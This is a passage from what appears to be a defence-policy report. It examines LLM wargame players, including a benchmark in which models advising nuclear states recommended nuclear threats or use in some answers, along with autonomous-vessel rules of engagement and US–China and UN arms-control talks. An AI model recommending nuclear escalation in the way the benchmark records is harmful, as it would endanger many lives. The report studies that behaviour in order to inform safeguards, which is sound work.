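*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) drops the back-and-forth of a game to collect far more answers. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In the escalation scenarios, a model advises a nuclear-armed country and picks one of five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The team varied the country and added sentences that raised the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts across all subjects. Eight American and Chinese models answered each prompt five times, for about 380,000 answers.

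The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers about escalation, depending on the model. Almost all of these were threats, and each model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

Gemini gave the same answer all five times on 72% of the prompts, more than any other model. It also chose nuclear use most often, so consistency doesn't show that a model is safe.

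The choice of country mattered more than the extra pressure. Averaged over all the models, the share of nuclear threats and use was 31% when the adviser worked for North Korea and 10% when it worked for the United States. The added sentences raised the share by at most 8 percentage points. Some of the difference between countries may be reasonable, because their nuclear policies differ, and the models often mentioned China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with, so they could not tell which differences were errors.

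These results seem to contradict Payne's, since one set of models almost never used nuclear weapons and the other did so in nearly every game. Part of the gap arises because each game in the tournament gave the models many chances to use them, with about 31 decisions on average, counting both sides. Even if each decision had only a 2% chance of nuclear use, and the decisions were independent, the chance of at least one use in a game would be 1 − 0.98<sup>31</sup>, or about 47%. The rest of the gap presumably comes from different models, a rival that fights back, and rules that reward escalation. A planner who cited only one of the two studies could mislead readers about how readily AI models use nuclear weapons.

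### What AI players are good for

AI players are most useful for finding moves that people have overlooked. If a model makes an unusual move in 1% of its runs, ten runs have only a 10% chance of showing it, but 300 runs have a 95% chance. No command could gather experts for 300 games. Planners can check each new move with the same four questions they ask about any other step, so it matters little if most suggestions are poor.

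The search can still miss whole kinds of behaviour. A staff that used Payne's models to look for ways out of the crisis would find no concessions, although in 2001 a carefully worded letter of regret helped bring an American crew home from China. The staff could tell some of the AI players to end the crisis on any terms their government could survive. Keating notes that other researchers have got less escalatory advice by changing the prompts.

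That flexibility is also a reason not to treat the results as forecasts. If a staff can make war more or less common by rewording the instructions, the share of runs that end in war is not an estimate of the chance of war. Running a model more times does not fix this, because a thousand runs of one model are more like a thousand conversations with one adviser than a survey of a thousand experts. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues compared their models with people on the same task, so it is unclear whether the 2024 finding of a poor match between models and people holds for newer models.

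AI players also have nothing to lose. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that helped to restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. Human players feel only a weak version of that fear, since Keating's group of generals made its decisions over coffee and bagels and nobody was going to die. But people bring habits and loyalties from their careers, and an officer who has commanded sailors may hesitate even when the rules of the game give no reason to.

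*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that abstract games between models provide little insight into how real conflicts escalate. Its author uses more specific scenarios, including a war between the United States and China over Taiwan in 2030, and gives the model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from human exercises. The stated aim is to explore, not predict. Better background material should prevent some foolish moves, but the model could also repeat the assumptions in that material.

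### Playing the worked case

Indo-Pacific Command could begin with three free games between human teams in separate rooms. Each game would start just before the first shot, and umpires would tell the teams only what real sensors and reports would show. The staff could then run the AI models several hundred times, varying the wording, the countries' names and the instructions, and have people review any move not already in the scenario.

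The last stage would be an experiment on the rule that the command has to set in 2028. Half the teams would play with vessels that may return fire after losing contact, and half with vessels that must hold their fire. Under the first rule, a dice roll would decide whether a vessel that had lost contact fired by mistake. Under the second, the Chinese side could board and tow away some of the vessels. The main result would be whether anyone attacked a base.

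With 48 teams, the command would still have to choose between realism and more games. If people play both sides, it gets only 24 games, 12 for each rule. With so few, the experiment would have roughly a 30% chance of missing even a fall in attacks on bases from 75% of games to 25%. Scripting China's moves would double the number of games, but a script can't react as people do when they are surprised, frightened or persuaded. The staff could use a script for the experiment and draw its moves from China's play in the three free games, so that at least some of them come from people who were trying to win.

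## Using the scenario in military planning

The worked case was built to inform one decision, the 2028 rules for American uncrewed vessels near Taiwan. Its findings also affect the Pentagon's tests, training, war plans and purchases.

The most direct use of the scenario is to review rules of engagement, the orders that set out when forces may fire. In the scenario, an American vessel that has lost contact fires the first shot because it is allowed to return fire at anything it classifies as an attacker. Indo-Pacific Command's staff could keep that rule, make cut-off vessels hold their fire, or let them fire only at objects that fly like missiles. The third option would have stopped the American vessel from firing at a Chinese vessel that was avoiding a fishing boat, but it would also prevent the vessel from firing on a crew that came to tow it away.

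Testing requirements could then limit the permission to conditions in which the software has passed tests. The navy never tested its vessels under jamming in heavy rain, so they would not have fired on that October night. Commanders would dislike a rule that could keep their fleet from firing in bad weather, but it would give them a strong reason to finish the tests.

Supervisors could practise responding when a third of their vessels stop reporting, and senior officials could practise the first two hours of the crisis, including writing to Beijing before they know whether anyone has died.

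A contingency plan covers a crisis that may never happen, and planners add *branches* for events that depart from the main plan. One branch might begin after uncrewed vessels exchange fire and sailors die. It would give the president an alternative to sending a carrier towards Taiwan, such as holding reinforcements outside the range of Chinese missiles while the navy releases its recordings. Each branch needs a trigger, forces that can carry it out and a named person who decides. Priebe and colleagues add that planners should examine the aftermath of a war, even one that goes as they expect.

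The scenario supports buying backup communications and equipment to make recordings that the navy can show to outsiders. It can't be used to decide how many vessels the United States needs, because it follows a single encounter. The Pentagon uses scenarios of whole wars for that.

### How official scenarios shape forces and budgets

In the 1990s each armed service made its own assumptions about future wars, and its analysis tended to favour the forces it already wanted. The defense secretary had no objective way to choose between more ships and more fighter aircraft, according to GAO's *Defense Strategy* (2019), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. In 2002 the Pentagon set up a common process with three documents for each threat:

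1. A *Defense Planning Scenario*, from the policy office, describes the threat, the enemy's capabilities, American aims and the assumptions that analysts should use.
2. A *concept of operations*, from the Joint Staff, explains how American forces would respond and lists the main units.
3. A *Detailed View*, from the Pentagon's cost and programme analysts, refines the numbers and types of units.

The services put the information in the scenario documents into their own campaign models, estimate what forces they need, and use the results to support their budget requests. The forces listed in the documents are meant as a starting point for analysis, not a list of what to buy.

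The process required so much detail that one Detailed View took between one and two years, and the analysts stopped making them. The Joint Staff stopped writing concepts of operations in 2015. By 2018 many of the approved scenarios described out-of-date enemy capabilities, but the services were still using them to prepare budgets. Officials told GAO that the services made sure their favourite forces appeared in the starting point, and avoided bolder analysis that might lead to cuts in their forces. All four services tended to assume that their units would be highly ready for war, even though they were reporting readiness problems.

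Senior leaders made little use of the Pentagon's planning scenarios, even for the decisions the scenarios were meant to inform. Michael Fitzsimmons, who had worked on them, gives an example in *Scenario Planning and Strategy in the Pentagon* (2019), a monograph for the U.S. Army War College. In 2011 President Obama asked for $400 billion in savings over ten years. The Joint Staff and the cost analysts each studied what to cut, using current war plans and operations instead of the scenarios. Many commanders doubted that the scenarios were valid, and few senior leaders knew the complicated documents well. Fitzsimmons concludes that the scenarios had little influence on the resulting strategy or budget. Indo-Pacific Command's staff should therefore keep the worked case short enough for a commander to read and challenge.

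The Pentagon has since changed its rules. GAO reports that a February 2022 memorandum tells analysts to include at least one case built on the approved scenarios, add others that depart from that case, and offer several options. Analysts must also show how the results change if new technology performs better or worse than expected. This last requirement is especially important for autonomous weapons because nobody knows how well they will work under jamming.

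In August 2025 the Pentagon abolished its joint system for setting weapon requirements and returned the job to the services, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development*. A council of senior officers now ranks "Key Operational Problems" every year. *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities*, a memorandum by Deputy Defense Secretary Feinberg, creates a board to match funding to that list. A staff that wants backup communications for its drone boats will probably have to show which of the listed problems the backup would help solve.

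Outsiders can follow this process but cannot see its inputs. GAO had to omit even the status of individual scenarios from its public report. The public *National Defense Strategy* of January 2026 gives no force size or structure, and CSIS could not establish in *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers* whether a classified version exists. CSIS notes that the internal guidance of 2025 centred on a Chinese seizure of Taiwan and reportedly called it the Pentagon's "sole pacing scenario".

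None of these documents shows what the Pentagon assumes about autonomous weapons, or whether any official scenario begins with a mistake by such a weapon. If an invasion is the only scenario that drives planning, analysts will favour vessels that shoot quickly, the trait that starts the fighting in the worked case.

### Assumption-based planning

At the end of the Cold War, RAND developed a method for the US Army that looks for the weak points in an existing plan. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, divide it into five steps:

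1. List the plan's important assumptions. An assumption is important if the plan would have to change significantly without it.
2. Pick out the vulnerable ones, which a plausible event could make false within the period that the plan covers.
3. Choose signposts, events or thresholds that clearly show an assumption becoming more or less vulnerable.
4. Define *shaping actions*, which usually try to keep the assumption true.
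5. Define *hedging actions*, which prepare for its failure.

People planning a picnic can't shape the weather, but they can hedge by clearing a room indoors. In his 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning*, which reused the title of an earlier work, Dewar calls the assumptions that pass the first two steps "load-bearing, vulnerable".

The most useful assumptions to find are often the unstated ones. Dewar and colleagues found 23 assumptions in a draft army concept for future warfare, and the army had never written down eight of them. One of the eight was that American long-range weapons would be effective, and the concept would have had serious problems if they weren't. The army had written down that it would fight alongside other countries' forces, but this assumption wasn't important in RAND's sense, because the army would operate in much the same way without them.

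For the worked case, the staff might start with four assumptions behind the 2028 rules. The thresholds are illustrative.

| Assumption | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisors will keep contact with nearly all vessels | More than 10% of vessels lose contact in an exercise | Buy a second, different communications link | Let cut-off vessels fire only at missiles |
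| The software works as well in a crisis as in tests | Any near miss, or an error rate above the agreed limit | Finish the tests under jamming and fix the faults | End the permission to fire in untested conditions |
| Beijing will believe that a mistaken shot was a mistake | China rejects the American account of a minor incident | Explain in advance what evidence Washington would provide | Prepare recordings that contain no secrets |
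| Japan will allow the use of its bases throughout | Tokyo attaches new conditions to an exercise | Agree beforehand what the vessels may do from Japanese ports | Prepare to support them from Guam |

A good signpost is both unambiguous and genuine. The Chinese television footage of boats firing under jamming was neither, because it was propaganda. The American near miss in 2029 was a much better signpost, but the navy had not decided in advance what it would change after a near miss, so it corrected one fault and carried on. Each signpost needs someone assigned to watch for it and a response that takes effect automatically unless a senior official cancels it.

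The staff can't do everything in the table at once. Dewar and colleagues suggest asking how soon the assumption could fail, whether there would be any warning, and how long the action would take. The action can wait if a warning would leave enough time for it, or if the staff could take it quickly enough after a failure that came without warning. Otherwise they should act now. A mistaken shot would come without warning, and engineers might need a week to remove the secrets from a vessel's recordings, so they should do that work in 2028. Tokyo would probably debate new limits on its bases for months, so most of the preparations on Guam could wait for the signpost.

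The best-known success of scenario planning comes from the oil company Shell. While Shell was considering an expensive gas platform in the North Sea, its planners worried that better relations between the Soviet Union and Western Europe would let cheap Soviet gas into the Western European market. They watched for reformers who might open up the Soviet economy, and Mikhail Gorbachev was on their list. To hedge, Shell cut the cost of the platform and avoided paying high prices for other oil companies. When oil prices collapsed, it could buy reserves for half what they had cost six months earlier.

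That account comes from Peter Schwartz, who had run scenario planning at Shell. A company that hedged against a collapse that never came would be less likely to tell its story. Dewar and colleagues admit that nothing can prove in the short term that such a method works, and propose judging it by whether planners find it useful. That is a weak test, since people can find a method useful without making better decisions. But the method takes few resources, and a wrong entry in the table does little harm as long as someone keeps checking the signposts.

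### Comparing options across several futures

A rule designed for the worst future may do badly in others. The table compares the three rules for cut-off vessels in three futures: uneventful patrols, an accidental clash like the worked case, and a deliberate Chinese attack. The illustrative figures combine losses of lives, vessels and money on a single scale, and lower is better.

| Rule for cut-off vessels | Quiet patrols | Accidental clash | Chinese attack |
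|---|---|---|---|
| Return fire at any attacker | 5 | 90 | 100 |
| Hold fire | 10 | 20 | 150 |
| Fire only at missiles | 15 | 35 | 115 |

Firing only at missiles costs the most in quiet times because it requires extra sensors and tests. The Chinese attack has the highest cost under every rule, so a planner who cares only about the worst future will choose the rule with the lowest cost in that attack, which is to return fire, at a cost of 100.

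Minimax regret, a rule the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, leads to a different choice. An option's *regret* is its loss minus the loss of the best option in the same future. In an accidental clash, returning fire has a loss of 90 and holding fire has a loss of 20, so the regret of returning fire is 70. The planner finds each option's largest regret across all the futures and picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

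| Rule for cut-off vessels | Quiet patrols | Accidental clash | Chinese attack | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return fire at any attacker | 0 | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Hold fire | 5 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Fire only at missiles | 10 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Firing only at missiles is the best rule overall, although another rule does better in each of the three futures. It is never far behind, which makes it attractive to a commander who doesn't know which future is coming.

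Minimax regret ignores probability, which can be a serious fault. If a clash and an attack are equally likely, each must have more than about a 17% chance for firing only at missiles to have the lowest average loss. At 5% each, its average loss is 21, compared with 14 for returning fire. The method is most useful when people cannot even roughly agree on the probabilities. When they can, the staff should also show the commander the average losses.

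The recommended rule can also change when someone adds an option that nobody would choose. Suppose someone adds a fourth rule, to fire first at anything that comes close, with losses of 30 in quiet times, 150 in a clash and 40 in an attack. Its largest regret is 130, the highest of the four. But because it does so well against an attack, the largest regret of firing only at missiles rises to 75. Returning fire stays at 70 and becomes the recommended rule. An official who wanted looser rules could add the fourth option for this reason, so the staff should settle the list of options before anyone estimates the losses.

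### Buying underwater drones

The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, tested a possible purchase in a two-day wargame in November 2025. The weapons were underwater drones with a range of more than 1,000 kilometres, which AI would control while they were submerged. No country has used such drones in combat or fielded them in large numbers, so the designers had to assume what they could do. Garlauskas (2026), in *Aquatic Tiger*, describes three turns of a crisis over Taiwan:

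1. China ordered ships and aircraft bound for Taiwan to go to the mainland for inspection. American drones got into position and watched, but other equipment took better pictures for the public, and China did not change its plans.
2. A Chinese frigate sank a Taiwanese coast guard vessel. Soon afterwards the frigate exploded and sank, apparently after a hit from a torpedo or an underwater drone. The Chinese team assumed that the United States was involved, declared a full blockade and attacked bases on Taiwan.
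3. The United States and China fought over the routes to Taiwan. In the narrow, shallow Taiwan Strait, China destroyed the drones faster than new ones could arrive. In the Luzon Strait, between Taiwan and the Philippines, groups of drones sank Chinese ships.

Garlauskas concludes that the drones would help only if used in large numbers and planned for early, and that even then they would not be decisive. The umpires had to estimate the effects of weapons that barely exist. The leader of the American team later suggested that the umpires had undervalued large groups of drones with small warheads, and one game cannot settle that disagreement.

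By a rough calculation, a small purchase would do little. Suppose a commander wants to keep 50 drones in place and each takes ten days to get there. If China destroys 10% of them a day, the United States has to send five replacements a day, or 150 a month. At 30% a day, it has to send 450 a month. Each replacement has to leave ten days before the commander needs it. Whether the purchase makes sense therefore depends largely on the loss rate. The game left open both the drones' cost and how well Chinese countermeasures, such as nets, would work.

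The Pentagon could find out more cheaply by buying enough drones for realistic trials and paying a manufacturer to be ready to expand production. It would order thousands only if losses in the trials stayed below a limit it had set beforehand. For the Taiwan Strait, the game suggested that drones launched from Taiwan's coast would be far better than American ones that have to travel through the straits at either end.

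Early deployment is a harder choice. The drones are slow, and planners must choose each drone's equipment before it leaves, which is an argument for sending them before a crisis becomes a war. Garlauskas argues that the drones' unclear origin would limit the risk of escalation. But in the second turn, the Chinese team blamed the United States for the loss of the frigate without knowing what had sunk it, which suggests otherwise. A government with secret armed drones nearby would struggle to prove that it was not responsible for an attack.

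A reasonable compromise is to send unarmed surveillance drones early and keep armed ones further back until the president decides to use them, although some of the armed drones would then arrive late. The Pentagon would also have to decide who may authorize an attack by a drone that cannot communicate, which the game did not explore.

### Recognizing misuse

Albacore, which develops underwater drones, gave money and technical input for *Aquatic Tiger*. That is a reason to check the game's assumptions about the drones, but it does not read like an advertisement. Albacore's staff did not help write the results, which include a stretch of water where the drones failed and a list of ways to defeat them. A scenario written to justify a purchase usually has the weapon arrive on time, work as its maker promised and face an unprepared enemy.

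Misuse of scenarios inside the Pentagon can be harder to see. In 2011 the head of its cost analysis office cut back her staff's work on scenarios, partly because the models had become too complicated for anyone to follow. Fitzsimmons reports that many officials thought the armed services were using the models to defend what they already wanted to buy.

Relying on a single future is another warning sign. The two wars the Pentagon imagined in the 1990s did not include one in Afghanistan, where it had to fight in 2001. If a scenario has no signposts, its users cannot tell that they are preparing for the wrong future. If it has no revision date, it can stay in use long after its facts are out of date, as the Pentagon's were by 2018. The staff could revise the worked case every year, when the Pentagon reviews its directive on autonomous weapons, and after any near miss.

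A reader can judge a finished scenario with these questions:

- Whose decision is it for, and what would that person do differently after reading it?
- Does each step have a cause, an actor with a motive, and a capability that exists or has funding?
- Which assumptions would change the advice if they were false?
- Is there a version in which the authors' preferred option fails?
- Who paid for it, and what do they sell or command?
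- What did the authors change after someone challenged it?
- Who is watching the signposts, and when is the next revision due?

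## Testing safeguards and agreements against the scenario

A safeguard helps in the worked case only if it interrupts the sequence of events between the first jamming and Chinese missile launchers leaving their garrisons. For each safeguard, Indo-Pacific Command's staff can identify the step it is meant to interrupt and ask whether it would act in time, whether it would help if only the United States adopted it, and whether either side could detect cheating by the other. They also need to know what military disadvantage it would create, because commanders will waive a safeguard if they expect it to lose them a battle.

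### Limits the United States could adopt alone

The Pentagon's directive already requires designers to keep an attack within the time and area the commander intended, but it sets no numerical limits. The command could set its own limits.

A limit on *area* would keep armed American vessels some distance from Chinese ones and leave close monitoring to unarmed vessels. If this cut close encounters from 1,000 a month to 100, and each carried a 0.1% chance of a wrongful attack, the chance of at least one such attack in a month would fall from 63% to about 10%. China could check the distance with its own radar. But Chinese vessels could close the gap, so the limit works only if the American vessels retreat when approached. Armed vessels would also have further to travel to reach the ships they are supposed to protect, and China could easily seize the unarmed vessels.

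A limit on *duration* would withdraw the permission to fire after a set time without contact. A 1907 Hague convention set a similar limit for drifting contact mines, banning them unless they became harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lost control. If the 13 American vessels lost their links at 1:45 a.m., fifteen minutes before the first shot, a ten-minute timer would have disarmed them at 1:55. The one-hour limit of 1907 would have changed nothing.

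A short timer could be a serious weakness, because an enemy who learns of it can jam the vessels for ten minutes and then attack them. The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* argues that defending the island requires fully autonomous weapons, because they can complete missions when jamming cuts off communication. If that is right, a ten-minute timer would disable the fleet at the start of an invasion. Commanders could use a short timer in peacetime and a long one in war, but they would have to make the change before the jamming began, so the fleet would still be vulnerable in the first hours of a surprise attack.

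A limit on *target type* would let cut-off vessels fire only at objects that fly like missiles. This rule did best in the earlier comparison of options. It would have prevented the first American shot whatever China did. If a Chinese vessel had made the first mistake, the American vessels would have tried to shoot down its missiles without attacking the vessel. They would also have been unable to defend themselves against a boat full of explosives or a crew trying to tow them away. The rule would not reassure Beijing, which cannot see it from outside, but it can still prevent a wrongful shot.

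*Recall* works only on vessels that are still in contact. At 2:00 a.m. supervisors could have ordered 27 of the 40 American vessels to leave, but not the 13 that had lost contact, including the three that opened fire. Recall can keep a clash small, and it is only a minor disadvantage in battle unless the enemy can forge the order, which might send the whole fleet home.

All these limits can work even if only the United States adopts them, but they would then prevent only American mistakes. If the two fleets are equally likely to fire first by accident, even a perfect American safeguard would prevent only half of the accidental first shots.

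*Human approval near nuclear forces* is meant to interrupt a later step, the American strike on Wednesday night that damages links used by China's nuclear forces. People already approve that strike in the worked case, so requiring human approval alone would change nothing. For the safeguard to work, the official who approves the strike has to know which targets also serve nuclear forces, and there are hours to check. But sparing those targets would leave some launchers that threaten American bases in action for longer.

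Software could help identify the shared targets, but officials might not believe it. In an exercise for the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023), a study of AI in nuclear command, participants discounted information from AI tools. It would be safer for human analysts to list the shared targets in peacetime. The command could also keep autonomous weapons away from Chinese missile submarines and mobile launchers altogether. China could see some of the drones staying away, but not the approval rule behind it.

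### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have announced several understandings since 2024, but only some of them exist in writing.

| Subject | What exists in writing | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions to use nuclear weapons, November 2024 | A sentence in the official account of the Biden–Xi meeting | Any rule for software that warns or advises leaders |
| AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Similar items in both governments' lists of results | A public definition of an incident |
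| Military crisis communication, September 2026 | A promise in China's list to conclude a memorandum | The memorandum |
| Humans in military decisions, November 2026 | No published joint text | Agreed wording and a definition of "involved" |

The nuclear statement affirms "the need to maintain human control" over the decision to use nuclear weapons. No machine in the worked case can make that decision, so the statement applies to what might happen after the case ends. Neither government can verify that the other is complying. The statement would still be useful on the last day if it made each government less afraid of an automatic launch, but it would not prevent a person from launching because of a false warning.

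The September agreement came out of Xi's state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a communication channel for AI incidents and an "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. It adds, outside the eight numbered items, that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible".

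In the American text, by contrast, the dialogue and the channel concern "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for advanced AI, as quoted by Lonergan (2026) in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*. The software that steers a drone boat and classifies other boats does not fit that term. An American official could reasonably decide to report a wrongful shot by such a boat through a military channel, while a Chinese official waits for news in the AI one. The governments could settle this with one sentence specifying which channel covers uncrewed weapons.

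Even a good channel would be too slow to stop the shooting, which ends by 2:10 a.m., half an hour before the first reliable reports reach the capitals. But it could prevent the next mistake. At 6:00 a.m. the president, unaware that 24 Chinese sailors are dead, publicly accuses China of an unprovoked attack. Before then, Washington could send a written message saying that nobody ordered the attack, that the remaining U.S. vessels are leaving, and that it will provide recordings. Sending the message requires no commitment from China, but the United States cannot make anyone in Beijing read it.

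The channel might do more good if the navies used it a year earlier, in 2029, when each navy in the worked case hides a near miss. If the American navy had reported its own, Beijing would have had a reason in October 2030 to believe that American software makes mistakes. The admirals would object that they were telling a rival about a weakness. They could reveal less by reporting the incident without the conditions that caused it.

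The Shenzhen talks of 19 November are harder to assess. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports an agreement to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability". Treasury Secretary Bessent described the understanding about military AI to CNBC, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned it. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", which is broader and vaguer than what Bessent described.

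Bessent also gave two different standards. In the longer quotation in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026), he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that such systems make, then that the systems should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first standard would cover a drone boat that returns fire, but the second probably would not. Planners should therefore not count on the understanding to restrain either fleet until the two governments publish a text.

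### Gaps in the rules for encounters

The United States and China already have rules for encounters between their warships and military aircraft. A 2014 memorandum covers encounters at sea and in the air, and a 2015 supplement adds detail on aircraft. Pacific navies also agreed on a Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea in 2014. All three build on older rules, such as the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea.

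In *Uncrewed but Confident*, Shugart (2024), a retired American submarine officer, found that the 2014 memorandum and the code both appear to exclude uncrewed vessels from their definitions of a warship. Shugart also found gaps in their rules. The memorandum tells commanders not to shine lights at another ship's bridge or lasers at its crew, but does not mention blinding a drone's sensors or jamming its control link. Its radio procedures assume equipment that an uncrewed vessel may not carry. The rules for aircraft are ambiguous about how a drone should avoid a collision and say little about what two drones should do when they meet.

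Three of these gaps matter in the worked case:

- Both sides jam each other's control links, which causes the first step. A ban on jamming in peacetime would interrupt it, and each side could detect a violation. The cost is high, because jamming is one of the few ways to stop a drone without shooting at it.
- A Chinese vessel turns to avoid a fishing boat, and American software takes the turn for an attack. A crewed ship can signal a turn with its whistle or explain it by radio. An agreed signal that another vessel's software could recognize might have prevented the shot, provided it got through the rain and the jamming.
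- In one of the milder versions, Chinese crews tow away American vessels. The memorandum says that neither side should board or salvage the other's military vessels without consent, but China could argue that this does not protect a vessel with nobody aboard.

The collision regulations will not be updated for autonomous ships in time. Shugart's full report for CNAS, *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), noted that the International Maritime Organization planned mandatory rules for these ships in 2028. That date has since slipped into the 2030s.

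China may not want these encounters to become safer. Shugart thinks Chinese officials try to discourage American operations near China by deliberately making them seem risky. Clear rules would make it easier for the United States to keep its vessels there. But Chinese military writing also stresses "effective control" in a crisis, which includes avoiding accidental war. An American negotiator would have to persuade Beijing that the threat uncrewed fleets pose to this control outweighs the value of unsafe encounters in discouraging American operations.

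### Shugart's wargame

Shugart proposed three ways to fill the gaps. The United States and its allies could declare that they will apply the existing rules to their own uncrewed craft. Washington and Beijing could make small amendments to the 2014 and 2015 texts. Or they could negotiate a fuller agreement that sets radio frequencies for uncrewed craft, bans putting nuclear weapons aboard them, and creates a way to announce that one is out of control. It could also let either military announce, in a crisis, areas that only unarmed craft may enter.

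CNAS tested the proposals in a game with Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution. An attendee described the game in Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, written for a charitable funder that had given CNAS $100,000 for the project. The game was set in 2030, with China holding live-fire exercises around the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. The United States sent a carrier group to support the Philippines, and both sides had large numbers of uncrewed craft in the area. The organizers divided the participants into groups and asked each to imagine how the crisis would develop with different measures already in place.

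According to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*, the participants concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt the rules even if China refuses or cheats. Shugart told the outlet that Washington "likely isn't giving away much", because it would probably program its craft to behave that way anyway. If so, the declaration would change American behaviour very little, and most of the benefit would have to come from making that behaviour easier for China to predict.

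The game provided weaker support for the measures in a severe crisis. Shugart reports that both sides might set them aside, because uncrewed craft are useful for applying pressure without killing anyone. He calls a clash involving uncrewed craft a "half-rung" on the escalation ladder. A government could destroy a drone to show resolve and then stop, but only if no stray shot hits a crewed ship such as a frigate.

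The game is weak evidence for or against any particular measure. It was one exercise at a one-day workshop in Washington, and accounts of it do not report how many groups made each decision. It is more useful for finding objections, such as that governments might abandon the rules when they need them most.

That objection matters in the earlier example of tense and calm standoffs, because nearly all of the 27% chance that all six steps happen comes from the tense half. Rules that work perfectly in calm standoffs but fail in tense ones would leave the total at 27%. But if years of predictable encounters reduced the share of standoffs that become tense from 50% to 30%, the total would fall to 16%. Shugart similarly argues that the measures are most valuable in normal times because they may prevent a crisis.

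The "shoot second" declaration proposed at the workshop would fail in the worked case. Under it, a country promises that its autonomous weapons will return fire but never fire first. Both fleets already follow roughly this rule. The American vessel fires because its software classifies the attack as already under way, and so treats the shot as return fire.

The signal for a craft that is out of control looks more promising. If each of the 13 American vessels had switched on a special light when it lost its link, Chinese supervisors might have kept their own vessels away. Beijing would also have had evidence from before the first shot that nobody in Washington was directing the American vessels. The United States could adopt the signal on its own. However, the light would show Chinese crews which vessels they could board unobserved, and a government planning an attack could switch it on deliberately.

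### What each side can check

CNAS argues that rivals who distrust each other should agree mainly on things they can verify. Rivals can observe where many uncrewed craft go, how the craft behave in routine encounters, what lights and markings they carry and what they broadcast. A visual inspection may show whether some of them are armed. Rivals cannot readily tell whether a craft is under remote control, or what its rules let it do when it detects an apparent attack. Counting the craft in an area is also difficult, because many are small and some are built to avoid detection.

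Observation can be quite effective for verifying the visible items. If American vessels secretly ignored an agreed distance in 10% of encounters, China would have a 96% chance of seeing at least one violation in 30 observed encounters. The rule that matters most in the worked case, whether a vessel may return fire after losing contact, is one of the hardest to verify because nobody shoots at the vessel in peacetime and observers can't see how it would respond.

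Opening the software to inspectors would not solve this, because the inspectors would learn how to defeat the vessel, and its owner could install a different version after they left. Recordings are a better substitute. They can show afterwards what a vessel detected and why it fired, though they can't prove in advance that it will hold its fire.

According to CNAS, China tends to think that inspections favour the stronger side and wants trust to come before verification, whereas Western governments usually hope that verification will build trust. China also prefers multilateral arrangements to bilateral ones. An American proposal would have a better chance if it began with things China can observe from its own ships and aircraft, with no inspectors on either side.

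In a lecture in Beijing in June 2026, Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, made a more ambitious proposal, a moratorium on crossing critical technical thresholds that scientists would define (Yang, 2026, *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*). He wanted the United States and China to take up the idea. If the thresholds concern software, each country would again have to trust that the other was complying without being able to see it.

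### The UN process

Most countries want international rules on autonomous weapons. The main forum for negotiating them is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In 2023 they told an expert group to formulate elements of a possible agreement "without prejudging its nature". The group's Dutch chair turned these into a draft known as the rolling text. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that support for negotiating on that basis grew from 42 countries in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later.

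The next decision fell to a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. The Peruvian chair of one of its committees proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years, to produce a draft protocol by 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries in a UN General Assembly committee voted for a resolution calling for negotiations. Nine abstained, and the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

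The proposal was much weaker by the end of the conference. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how "protocol" was changed to "an instrument" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions was removed. At around 3:30 a.m. on the last night, "negotiate" was replaced with "elaborate". The expert group now has a mandate to elaborate an instrument by consensus in 2027 and 2028. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that countries will decide whether the instrument will be binding only after it is drafted.

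The main parties want different things:

- The United States favours voluntary, non-binding norms. Its vote in October is the clearest official record of its opposition to treaty negotiations.
- Russia argues that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons.
- China was not among the five that voted no. Its 2021 position paper, which Lonergan quotes, warned that military AI could cause "strategic miscalculation" and escalate conflicts. The paper it gave the UN talks in 2022 would ban only a very narrow class of weapons, so its support for talks does not commit it to giving up much.
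- The International Committee of the Red Cross wants binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force. It said it regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate them.
- Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants a treaty and had called for a one-year deadline. It counted 98 countries that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

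The Swiss president of the conference called the result a "significant step forward". It is one in that the group now has to draft an instrument rather than just its elements. But Russia and the United States can still prevent the instrument from becoming binding.

### A treaty or narrower measures

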